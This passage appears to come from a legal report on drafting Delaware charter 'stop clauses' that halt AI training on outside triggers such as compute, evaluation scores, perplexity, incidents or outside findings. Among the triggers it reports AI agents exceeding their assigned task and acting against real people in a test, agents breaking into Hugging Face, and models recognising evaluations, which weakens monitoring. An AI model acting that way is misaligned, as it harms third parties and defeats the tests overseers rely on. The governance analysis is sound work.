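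Bicoastal then offered to redeem the preferred stock with money from a third party, but Mesa refused because Bicoastal had not repaid the loan. The two sides later agreed on a new deadline of December 31, 1990, which Bicoastal also missed. In January 1991 Mesa elected three directors to a board that then had two. Bicoastal refused to recognize them. It argued, among other things, that the charter's ban on redemption was invalid under section 151(a), so Mesa had been wrong to refuse its offer.

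Bicoastal first objected that the ban depended on whether a redemption would breach the loan note, which it called a legal conclusion rather than a fact. The court disagreed because Bicoastal could find the answer by reading the note and its other contracts. Its creditors and stockholders could do the same, since the contracts were available from the SEC or through the stockholders' right to inspect company records.

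This reasoning helps define "ascertainable". The court looked at whether the people concerned could work out the answer from documents available to them, and accepted that they might have to interpret those documents. A stop clause that names a determining body does not have to rely on *Bicoastal* for this point, because the 1994 definition of "facts" already covers determinations. But the court's emphasis on access suggests a risk for a clause that depends on a secret finding. If an evaluator reported only to the company's management, stockholders might be unable to learn whether the halt had begun.

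Some companies deal with this problem in the certificate itself. In the clauses in Law Insider's *Facts Ascertainable Clause Samples*, the company typically promises to keep a copy of any outside agreement or document that a term relies on, and to provide it free to holders who ask. One version also covers "a decision by any body, person or entity". An AI developer could go further and promise to publish the determination.

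Bicoastal also argued that the charter did not set out the effect of the outside fact "clearly and expressly", because it referred to "any contract" without naming one. The court found it "entirely impractical" to name every present and future contract. The charter gave everyone notice that another contract could block the redemption, and the circumstances showed the parties intended to protect Mesa as a creditor. In reaching this conclusion, the court construed the stock's special rights strictly, as Delaware law requires.

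Bicoastal also objected that it and Mesa could privately agree to increase the debt under the note. Redemption would then cost more, which would harm the other stockholders as a charter amendment might, but without the vote that section 242 requires. The court replied that changing the note would not change the express terms of the charter. This is correct, but it does not fully answer the objection about the effect on the other stockholders. In *Seavitt*, Laster later explained *Bicoastal* on the narrower ground that the provision depended on a "binary factual input: breach or no breach".

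Finally, Bicoastal argued that the federal court's order had made redemption impossible. The Delaware court held that the cause of the failure did not matter, because Mesa's right arose if Bicoastal failed to redeem "for any reason". The order did not prevent Bicoastal from recognizing Mesa's directors. The court affirmed the judgment for Mesa, and the election took effect on February 6, 1991.

A company under a stop clause might make a similar excuse, such as a customer contract that required it to keep training. *Bicoastal* suggests that a drafter can prevent such arguments by stating that the halt applies regardless of the company's other obligations.

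### What the terms share, and how a stop clause differs

In each of these terms, the charter or certificate states the consequence of an outside fact. A J. P. Morgan stockholder could calculate the next dividend from the charter and published Treasury rates, and a Tropicana stockholder could read what would happen after a finding of unsuitability.

Many of the facts also arise for reasons unrelated to the charter, so a company cannot easily prevent the trigger from occurring. For example, the Federal Reserve publishes interest rates and gaming authorities investigate casino owners as part of their ordinary work. A stop clause would have the same protection if its determining body routinely tested AI models for its own purposes.

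The more careful documents include a fallback in case the outside fact becomes unavailable, but not every fallback would suit a stop clause. J. P. Morgan's final fallback was to continue the previous rate. The equivalent in a stop clause would let training continue if the determining body closed before making a finding, so a drafter who wanted training to stop in that case would have to write that into the clause.

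The main difference is that most preferred-stock terms adjust money or votes, while a stop clause forbids a line of business. If a company miscalculates a dividend, a court can order it to pay the difference, but no court can restore the months lost to a mistaken halt, and an award of money would not remove the danger from a model that the company should never have trained. Gaming terms come closest to a stop clause because they protect a casino's operating license, but they remove the unsuitable investor and let the casino stay open.

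## The difference between an outside fact and an outside rule

J. P. Morgan's preferred dividend changed with Treasury rates, but the formula that turned a rate into a dividend was always in the charter. In *Seavitt v. N-able*, in July 2024, the Court of Chancery held that section 102(d) does not allow a charter to refer to an outside document for the rule itself. An AI developer that has already published a long safety policy might want its charter to refer to that policy, to avoid redrafting it, but that reference would be similar to the one the court rejected.

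### Three references to a private contract

The software company N-able became independent in July 2021, when its parent, SolarWinds, distributed N-able's shares to SolarWinds stockholders. Before the split, the two private equity firms that controlled SolarWinds, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, rewrote N-able's charter and signed a stockholders agreement with the company. They put many of their special powers in the agreement, including the power to nominate six of the eight directors between them as long as each firm kept at least 20% of the shares.

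Three charter provisions mentioned the agreement, covering the number of directors, the filling of empty board seats and the removal of directors. Each was "subject to" rights under the agreement. For example, only the board could fill an empty seat, subject to those rights. If the seat had belonged to a director chosen by one of the firms, the agreement required the board to fill it with another person chosen by that firm. Someone who read only the charter would learn that an exception existed, but not what it was.

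A stockholder, Brian Seavitt, asked the court to declare many of the firms' powers invalid because they took decisions away from the board. Section 141(a) lets a charter take decisions away from the board, and N-able argued that the three references had made the agreement part of its charter. It cited section 102(d) as its authority for this technique, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Laster noted with surprise that no earlier case had addressed whether a charter could incorporate a private contract.

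### The court's argument

Laster took his definitions of "fact" and "provision" from *Black's Law Dictionary*. A fact is "an aspect of reality", or an event or circumstance "as distinguished from its legal effect, consequence, or interpretation". A provision is a clause in a statute, contract or other legal instrument. The examples of facts in section 102(d) are all things that happen, so he concluded that the section lets a charter's own provisions depend on specific outside facts, but doesn't let the charter bring in further provisions from elsewhere. The rules on preferred stock supported this reading. A board that creates a new series must state the terms in a certificate of designations, and cannot just announce that the stock exists and refer investors to another document.

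The dictionary definition alone cannot settle the question, because the presence of a clause in a contract is also an aspect of reality, and anyone with a copy can check it. The statutory definition of "facts" is open-ended too, since it "includes, but is not limited to" its examples. The more basic problem in N-able was that Section 102(d) requires the charter to explain how an outside fact operates, and the words "subject to" did not do so.

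Laster also reasoned that the public record is incomplete if a charter borrows rules from a private contract. N-able replied that public companies file such agreements with securities regulators, and that a stockholder can demand a copy under section 220. Laster answered that private companies need not disclose their agreements, and the same Delaware law applies to them. A stockholder would also have to suspect that an agreement existed before asking for it, and then keep asking, because the parties could change it at any time. He added that N-able's public filing of its own agreement did not cure the statutory violation.

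Charters may be filed only partly to inform the public. *Why Charters* (2025), a law review essay, argues that modern charters are poorly designed for broad transparency. Venture capital investors often put details such as the name of a chosen director in a separate private agreement, perhaps for privacy. The essay compares charters to land records, which give a buyer reliable information about competing claims. This account still supports the result in *Seavitt*, because a land record that sent buyers to an unrecorded private contract would be of little use. But whether a document is public does not determine whether its terms are outside facts or outside provisions. Section 102(d) does not expressly require an outside fact to be public, and N-able's agreement was available to anyone who looked for it.

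The vote on charter amendments provides a firmer basis. The Delaware Supreme Court has required companies to follow the amendment procedure scrupulously. If the stockholders agreement were part of N-able's charter, its parties could change the charter by changing their contract, without asking the other stockholders. They had already amended the agreement once, in December 2021, changing some of the firms' nomination and consent rights.

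An outside determination can also change what a charter requires without a vote, but the stockholders have already approved the change it triggers. If they adopt a charter under which body B's finding halts training, they have approved the halt and left B to decide whether its condition is met. Stockholders who adopt a charter that is "subject to" a contract have instead agreed to whatever the parties later write.

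Laster's remaining argument is that a charter, like a statute, cannot incorporate a private contract. Delaware's legislature once created each corporation by a special act, and he reasoned that issuing a charter is still an exercise of state power, although the Secretary of State now does it routinely. The legislature cannot delegate its lawmaking power to private parties, so it could not pass a statute that incorporated a private contract. N-able pointed to Delaware's statute on limited liability companies, whose members write their own agreements. Laster replied that such an agreement is like a charter, because a statute authorizes it without making it part of the statute.

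This comparison is the weakest part of the opinion. Founders now write their own charters, and Delaware courts also treat a charter as a contract, which can often incorporate other documents. But the comparison offers a useful model for a stop clause. In an older passage that Laster quotes, the Delaware justices explained that the legislature must declare the policy of a law, but may let an official "ascertain the facts and conditions to which the policy and principles apply". Similarly, a charter can forbid the training and leave body B to find whether the condition for the ban exists.

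The court held that the three references were "nullities", which had no effect but did not invalidate the rest of each provision. The provision on the number of directors shows how narrow the holding was. It let the two firms set the number while they together held at least 40% of the common stock. Laster considered this power valid because the charter itself granted it, even though the choice of number was entirely the firms' own. The same provision's reference to the stockholders agreement had no effect.

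When a charter's reference to an outside document is a nullity, the rest of the provision can still take effect, which matters to anyone drafting a stop clause. Once the exception for the firms' rights was gone, N-able's charter gave the board the power to fill vacancies. If a charter allowed a company to train AI models "subject to" an outside document and a court disregarded the reference, the company would be free to train.

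### References that the court accepted

Laster admitted that facts and provisions can be hard to tell apart, and he had to reconcile his ruling with several earlier decisions. The most difficult was the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Bicoastal*, where the charter referred to every contract the company had. As he read the case, those contracts determined only whether a condition was met, and the charter itself stated the consequence.

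This reading is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his opinion. His dictionary definition separates facts from legal effects, and whether a company has breached a contract is a legal effect. Bicoastal and its lender could also have changed the answer by amending the loan, although they could not have added a new rule to the charter that way.

*Colon v. Bumble*, a 2023 decision, concerned the dating-app company's charter, which gave extra votes to shares held by the stockholders who were parties to an outside contract. The charter used the contract only to identify those stockholders and adopted none of its terms. Laster regarded the identity of the parties as an ascertainable fact.

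*Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* makes the distinction harder to maintain. AIM's bylaws used the definitions of "affiliate" and "associate" from federal securities law. A regulatory definition is a provision rather than an event, and Laster conceded that the bylaws had technically incorporated an outside standard that could change. He accepted this because the parties to a private contract cannot revise a federal regulation at will. He also compared this incorporation with section 394, which makes the DGCL and all its amendments part of every Delaware charter.

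The concern about amendments explains better than the dictionary why N-able's references failed and AIM's definitions did not. Under the dictionary meaning, both would have failed, but N-able and its favored investors could rewrite their agreement, while AIM could not rewrite federal law. Even so, *AIM* is weak authority for a charter because it involved bylaws, which section 102(d) does not cover, and nobody had challenged the definitions. *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference* (Stark, 2024) concludes only that the court left open whether a charter may incorporate a public rule that private parties cannot change.

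The location of the rule and, if it is outside the charter, who can change it therefore seem to matter most. A reference is safe if the charter contains the rule and the outside source supplies only an answer, such as a name or a number. A borrowed rule may be acceptable if it comes from a public authority, but probably not if the company can rewrite it.

### Statutes that treat agreements differently

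Many other American jurisdictions start from the Model Business Corporation Act, the American Bar Association's template for legislatures. The Iowa State Bar Association's *Report on the Review of IC Chapter 490 and the MBCA* lists Iowa, thirty-three other states and the District of Columbia as generally following it. The District's version, which FindLaw reproduces, directly resolves N-able's question by allowing outside facts to include "the terms of, or actions taken under, an agreement", whether or not the company is a party to it, and the terms of any other document. Maine has enacted the same language.

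This wording partly supports *Seavitt*, because it shows how a legislature can let an agreement's terms count as facts, and Delaware's legislature has not used such wording. But it also weakens the appeal to the dictionary, since lawmakers elsewhere saw no contradiction in calling a contract's terms "facts".

The District limits secrecy by requiring a filing. If a fact is not available from a recognized news source or a public document, or the affected stockholders have not received notice of it, the company must promptly file an amendment stating the fact. The filing doesn't need approval from the board or the stockholders. California's statute, in Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 109.5*, lets certain charter provisions depend on outside facts by referring to an agreement, but stockholders can obtain copies and must approve some changes.

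| | Delaware, following *Seavitt* | District of Columbia | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a charter provision draw on the terms of a private agreement? | Only for a specific fact, such as a breach or the names of the parties | Yes, where the code lets the provision depend on outside facts | Yes, for certain provisions |
| How can stockholders learn the terms? | The charter must contain any operative rule | From a public source, a notice or a filed amendment | The company must give them a free copy on written request |
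| Who must approve a change to the rule? | The board and stockholders, as for any charter amendment | The parties to the agreement; the filing needs no further vote | The parties, and also the stockholders if the company is a party and the change would materially alter specified share rights |

California protects stockholders' vote while letting the agreement stay outside the charter, so protecting stockholders doesn't require a complete ban on incorporation by reference. But a Delaware court could hardly invent California's system of copies and special votes, so the court in *Seavitt* had to either accept N-able's references or reject them.

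The stricter Delaware rule has an advantage for a stop clause, because a company that wants its charter to limit training must put the limit where management cannot change it alone. Under the District's wording, a charter could perhaps take its limits on training from the company's own safety framework, so long as it explained how they applied. Management could then weaken the framework and would, at most, have to file the new text.

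### The standing of *Seavitt* today

The court entered final judgment and N-able did not appeal, according to *N-able, Inc*, an account by the plaintiff's law firm, Saxena White. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore never reviewed the ruling on incorporation by reference. As a trial-court decision, the ruling is persuasive in later cases, but the Supreme Court could take a different view on appeal.

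In January 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Moelis*, a related case about a 2014 agreement between an investment bank and its founder. It set aside the trial ruling, which Laster had relied on (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred*). The plaintiff had sued too late, nearly ten years after the signing, and the justices did not decide whether the agreement was valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

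*Moelis* thus removed support for much of *Seavitt*, but not for its reading of section 102(d), which rested on the text of the statute and the procedure for amending a charter. *Moelis* might still affect the consequences of a faulty reference, because a voidable term, unlike a void one, stands unless someone challenges it in time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that, under *Moelis*, a court asks whether the company had any lawful way to adopt the term, even if it chose the wrong one. The court found the agreement in *Moelis* voidable rather than void because nothing barred adopting its terms "by charter amendment or other method" (quoted in Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*).

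By that reasoning, some of the terms N-able tried to incorporate might be voidable too, because it could have written them into its charter. Others would still be void. For example, one charter provision let the two firms remove directors with as little as 30% of the shares, and Laster struck it down because section 141(k) requires a majority. A company can lawfully put a ban on training in its charter, so a stockholder who waited many years to challenge a badly worded reference to one might lose. But even after that delay, the charter would not define the training it forbade.

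Lawyers have treated the ruling on section 102(d) as still valid after the 2024 change in the statute. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised companies to write substantive terms into the charter where feasible and to minimize references to outside agreements. Morris James' *Chancery Decision Provides Instructive Guidance on Referencing Private Agreements in Corporate Charters* calls the ruling "instructive", although the new law has superseded the rest of the decision.

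*Cecilian Partners, Inc. v. Company Fifteen, LLC* (David, 2026), a more recent case, supports the same view without citing *Seavitt*. Two investors had bought preferred interests in a Pennsylvania company whose operating agreement provided that new issues would not reduce the preferred investors' combined share below a fixed percentage. The business merged into a corporation and later moved to Delaware, but neither corporation's charter included this protection. After a new financing reduced the two investors' combined holding from 7.5% to about 3%, they argued that the protection had survived. Vice Chancellor David disagreed because special rights of preferred stock must appear in the charter, and this right did not. The decision does not interpret section 102(d), so it is weak support for *Seavitt*, but it shows that Delaware judges still expect a charter to contain its own terms.

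Section 122(18) now lets companies make governance promises like N-able's in an ordinary contract with stockholders, but it does not make such a contract part of the charter.

### Three wordings for a stop clause

A company with an existing safety policy might adopt the shortest possible reference to it:

> The corporation may train frontier models, subject to the company's safety framework.

This repeats N-able's mistake. The framework contains rules, and the charter does not explain which of them limit training or how. Management can usually revise a framework on its own, whereas N-able would have needed another party's consent to amend its contract. A court following *Seavitt* would probably disregard everything after the comma, leaving words that expressly permit training. Publishing the framework would make it easier to find but would not put its rules in the charter.

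Under section 102(d), an action by the corporation counts as a fact. Adopting a framework is such an action, but the framework's contents are not. A charter could therefore validly forbid training until the company has adopted and published a framework, but that clause would achieve little because any framework would satisfy it.

A better attempt would follow *Bicoastal* and forbid any training run that "would breach" the framework. The charter would then state the consequence, and the framework would determine only whether it applied. A court might still object that the developer could change that result at any time by rewriting its own framework. The contracts in *Bicoastal*, by contrast, bound the company to other parties. An AI developer could come closer to that case by contracting with an independent safety organization to follow the framework and change it only with the organization's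 consent. The charter could then forbid any training that would breach the contract.

The company could instead move the framework into the charter:

> The corporation shall not train any model that Schedule A forbids. Schedule A reproduces the company's safety framework as it stood on March 1, 2026.

If the filed charter includes Schedule A, there is no outside rule and this wording does not need section 102(d). Anyone can read the limits in the public record, and the company can change them only by amending the charter. Length is not an obstacle, since *Why Charters* puts a widely used model charter for venture-backed companies at over 17,000 words, although Amazon's has only slightly more than 1,000.

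The company must copy the framework's text into the charter, because *Seavitt* requires the operative rule to be there. Giving only the framework's date and web address would prevent later edits from changing the rule, which answers the concern about votes, but the rule itself would still be missing from the charter.

Copying a whole framework creates other problems, because companies write these documents as policies. A sentence about what the company "aims" to do does not prohibit anything. A passage that lets management revise the framework would conflict with section 242, whose procedure a charter cannot alter. The framework may also rely on a separate testing protocol or list of dangerous capabilities, and each reference would raise the *Seavitt* problem again. It would be safer to copy only the thresholds and prohibitions and write out any definitions they need.

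The drawback of this approach is its rigidity. Even a correction to Schedule A would require a board proposal and a stockholder vote. The company could follow a stricter policy, since the charter would set only a minimum, but it could not relax that minimum without the vote.

A company that wants its limits to keep up with the technology might prefer an outside standard:

> If a rule of regulator R classifies a model as X, the corporation shall not train that model.

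Here the charter contains the prohibition and the regulator's rule supplies the classification. Suppose the rule defines class X as every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The company can compare its planned training run with the published threshold. If the regulator later halves the threshold, the ban will cover more models without any charter amendment, but neither the company nor its stockholders can change the threshold themselves. The company may have to interpret the rule to apply it, as Bicoastal had to interpret its contracts.

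This is the safest of the three wordings, although some risk remains because *Seavitt* discussed public rules only in passing. The drafter can reduce that risk by making the regulator's act the trigger. A clause that applies "once regulator R, by rule or order, classifies a model as X" depends on an action by a body, which section 102(d) expressly counts as a fact. A clause that required the company to "comply with regulator R's rules on training, as amended" would be less secure, because the regulator would write the prohibition as well as decide which models it covered.

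A technical standard from a private standards organization is a harder case than a regulation. The developer may have employees on the committee that writes the standard, and outsiders may have to buy a copy to read it. The organization has no private contract with the company, but it also lacks a regulator's public authority. If the charter needs only a threshold from the standard, the drafter can avoid this difficulty by copying the figure from a dated edition into the charter. If the threshold has to change over time, the charter should instead state the ban itself and name the organization's finding about a particular model as the trigger, even though the organization may later change how it makes those findings.

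## Which AI triggers are ascertainable facts

Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code requires an "ascertainable" fact, so someone other than the drafter must be able to find out whether a trigger has occurred. Developers and regulators already measure AI models in ways a charter could use, such as counting the computation used in training, but outsiders can check some of these measures far more easily than others.

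### What "ascertainable" requires

Little Delaware authority explains what "ascertainable" means. The statute does not expressly require the fact to be public or objective. The most useful guidance is *Bicoastal*, where the outcome depended on contracts that creditors and stockholders could read. Neither *Bicoastal* nor *Seavitt* dealt with a technical measurement or with a fact that only the company could see.

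The Model Business Corporation Act has stricter wording than Delaware's rule. In the District of Columbia's version, which FindLaw reproduces, outside facts must be "objectively ascertainable", not just ascertainable. The statute's examples include interest rates, market indices and similar figures from a nationally recognized news source, as well as a determination by the corporation itself. Such a determination is hardly objective in the everyday sense, so "objectively" seems to mean that an outsider could confirm the company made it. The fact need not be public, because the statute has a separate procedure for facts outside the public record. A Delaware trigger that met the stricter wording would probably satisfy section 102(d) as well.

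A fact can be hard to measure and still be ascertainable. Two competent engineers with every record of a training run might need weeks to count the arithmetic operations, but they should reach nearly the same number. If the charter's trigger were instead that the model is "too dangerous", they could still disagree after reading the same records, because the charter would not specify how much danger is too much.

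Access is still a serious problem for stockholders. Since 2025, section 220 has mostly limited their inspection rights to formal documents, such as minutes and materials that went to the board. To get engineering records, a stockholder would usually have to sue and go through pretrial discovery. A charter could make access easier by requiring management to report the relevant figure to the board or publish it.

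### Training compute above a stated number

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

A charter that banned training runs above 10^26 operations would not need section 102(d), because the number would be part of the ban. The count becomes a trigger when crossing the threshold changes another rule. For example, once a run passes 10^26 operations, the charter might forbid the company to start another until an outside laboratory has tested the model.

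Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, on 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform:

> 50,000 × 10^15 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, because they sometimes wait for data and for one another. If they average 40% of full speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above California's threshold, but at 38% it is 0.98 × 10^26, just below. Two people whose estimates of the average differed by two percentage points could therefore disagree about whether the trigger had occurred.

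Engineers can check the result by estimating it from the model's design. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. For a model with 600 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens, that gives 9 × 10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold under California's method, but not under a clause that counts only the initial training.

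The developer holds most of this evidence, though a company that rents computers to it may have usage records and invoices. Developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A court could order the developer to produce its logs and have an expert make both calculations. Whether the total crossed the threshold would probably be clear unless the two were close.

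A developer could try to stay below the threshold by using a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or by describing one long run as several separate runs. The clause would need to specify which computation counts toward a model's total.

The larger weakness is that the number goes out of date quickly. In December 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Even so, a charter that had copied California's number would have missed many capable models.

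Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. The 50,000 chips in the example, running at 40% of full speed, would pass that threshold in about six days. A lower threshold would catch more models, including some that pose little danger, but it too would become less effective as training methods improve.

### A score on a named evaluation

An evaluation uses a set of tasks to test what a model can do. Evaluation scores are more relevant than compute to the concern behind a stop clause, and some are public. For example, the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, and a stockholder could look up a released model's score there in minutes.

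Even a published score can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an uncertainty range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a charter set its threshold at 155, the central estimate would be below it, but the top of the range would be above it. The charter would have to specify which figure counts. It would also have to specify the test version and testing conditions, since a model with better tools or more time can score higher.

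For an unreleased model, the company may be the only one with the test results. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Published reports also arrive late. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to July 15, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A trigger that depended on such a report could let a dangerous training run continue for weeks after the company had the result.

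A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could test a model with weak tools, give it too little time or postpone the test. The model's behavior may also distort the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

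This finding makes a good result harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test might behave more safely in it than in ordinary use. The finding does not show that the model hid its abilities or behaved differently in 96% of runs. The score would still be an ascertainable fact, but a clause that used it would depend on the model's behavior in the test, so it might not halt training when a halt was needed.

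Tests also become less useful as models improve. *My picture of the present in AI*, a commentary on AI progress, describes METR's older benchmark for the length of tasks that models can complete as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models score near the top of its range. In the most recent two years that Epoch AI studied, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Within a year or two, every new model could exceed a threshold that looked remote when the founders adopted it. The clause needs a fallback in case the test's owner then retires the test, like the J. P. Morgan dividend's fallback for missing Treasury rates.

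### A model's perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

> loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
>
> perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Developers often report the loss instead, which carries the same information.

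In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules. A charter that adopted the idea would have to supply all three.

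The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity could help compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a halt could start early. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

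Outsiders would have trouble checking it, however. The measurement normally requires the raw model from before reinforcement learning, and customers of a closed developer see only the finished product. Results also depend on the text and how it is divided into tokens. OpenAI measured its models on computer code kept out of training (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), while Anthropic used its own data and units. The published loss is 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but these figures cannot be used to tell which model is better. A clause would have to name the test text and the method of calculation, and an independent tester would need access to the model.

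Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for a stop clause is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. The last column adds a hypothetical limit that forbids any loss below 0.89:

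| Model | Loss | Capability score | Would the limit stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 but permit o3, which is more capable. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, because it comes from real models and the capability gaps are large.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen the number with almost no downside. For example, it could change the settings at the end of initial training without weakening the finished model. Customers pay for what that model can do, so they would not notice. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be highly capable in every other way.

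Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. He cites audits of four Claude models, in which those with stronger initial training showed less misaligned behavior. He treats this evidence as preliminary, partly because the model that did best in the audits was also the most aware of being tested. A stop clause with only a perplexity trigger would give the company that adopted it the same incentive.

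Ivanov's study helps estimate how quickly a perplexity threshold would become outdated. Across 19 open-weight models, Ivanov found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, about 52% of the overall rate for the best open-weight models. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and the models just inside the limit would still become more capable every year.

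### A defined serious incident

A charter could instead require training to halt after a harmful incident. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident. Hospital and police records could establish the injury, but it would be harder to establish whether the developer had lost control of the model or a person had misused it.

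A recent incident shows why the definition matters. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and tightened its security, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The incident happened at a government institute, so a clause limited to events on the developer's own computers would not cover it, even if the agents ran on that developer's model. A clause that required bodily injury might not cover it either.

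Who holds the evidence depends on where the harm occurs. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own records, and METR later investigated. If an agent escapes its restrictions inside a developer's own network, only the developer may know. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the public cannot request those reports.

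A company facing a halt would have a reason to call an incident minor or blame a contractor, and it might search less carefully for incidents. A drafter can limit disputes over whether an incident counts by defining the trigger as an observable event, such as unauthorized access to another organization's computers, whether or not it was "serious".

An incident trigger, such as unauthorized access or a death, is the least likely of the measurable triggers to become outdated. Unlike a test score, such an event will mean much the same in ten years. But the trigger works only after harm has begun, and for the worst harms a halt at that point could be useless. It fits best as a supplement to a trigger that gives earlier warning.

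### "Catastrophic risk" in general words

A clause that halts training "if a model poses a catastrophic risk" gives a stockholder nothing definite to look up. Founders who distrust all of the measures above might still prefer it, because it covers dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for and does not tie the company to a benchmark that may soon be obsolete.

The company would hold most of the evidence about its model, but even complete evidence might not settle whether the risk was catastrophic. One expert might apply that word to a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, while another might require one in ten. Management could use that disagreement to keep training, and a stockholder could use it to challenge an ordinary training run. The clause's wording would not become outdated, but people's understanding of it could change with each new model.

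SB 53 has a narrower definition, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a specified kind. The numbers make the harm much clearer, but someone must still decide whether a risk that has not materialized is "foreseeable and material".

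A Delaware court might find the general phrase "catastrophic risk" meaningful. Judges regularly apply broad contract terms, such as "material adverse effect" in merger agreements, after hearing experts. But those disputes usually concern events that have already happened, and section 102(d) separately requires that the fact be ascertainable. A clause that used only the general phrase would therefore be the easiest of the five to attack. Even if it survived, the parties might need a trial to learn whether training had to stop.

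Developers' safety frameworks are usually more specific. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An evaluator can test for that ability by giving novices a simulated task with and without the model. Interpreting the results would still require judgment, but two evaluators would be looking for the same thing.

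### Replacing the raw fact with a finding

Because of these problems, a drafter may prefer a trigger such as "laboratory B has found that the model can do X". The outside fact is then the laboratory's finding. A dated, signed finding is easier to prove than the model's ability, and a stockholder can read it without understanding the experiment behind it.

A named body can also weigh several kinds of evidence. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A charter that set out this combination as a formula would be complicated and soon outdated. If the clause defined the required finding broadly enough, the named body could replace a test that was no longer useful without a charter amendment.

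But the evaluator must be able to see the evidence. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. If the company could end that access without consequence, it could prevent the finding that would trigger the halt, so a careful drafter would make refusal of access a trigger too.

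## Determinations by outside bodies and by the company itself

It is easier to prove that a laboratory made a finding than that a model has an ability, but a clause that relies on such a finding lets an outsider stop the company's main business. Directors could reasonably object that running the business is their job. Delaware courts have dealt with that objection for seventy years, mostly in disputes over private contracts, and much of their reasoning does not apply to a charter.

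### The argument for an outside trigger

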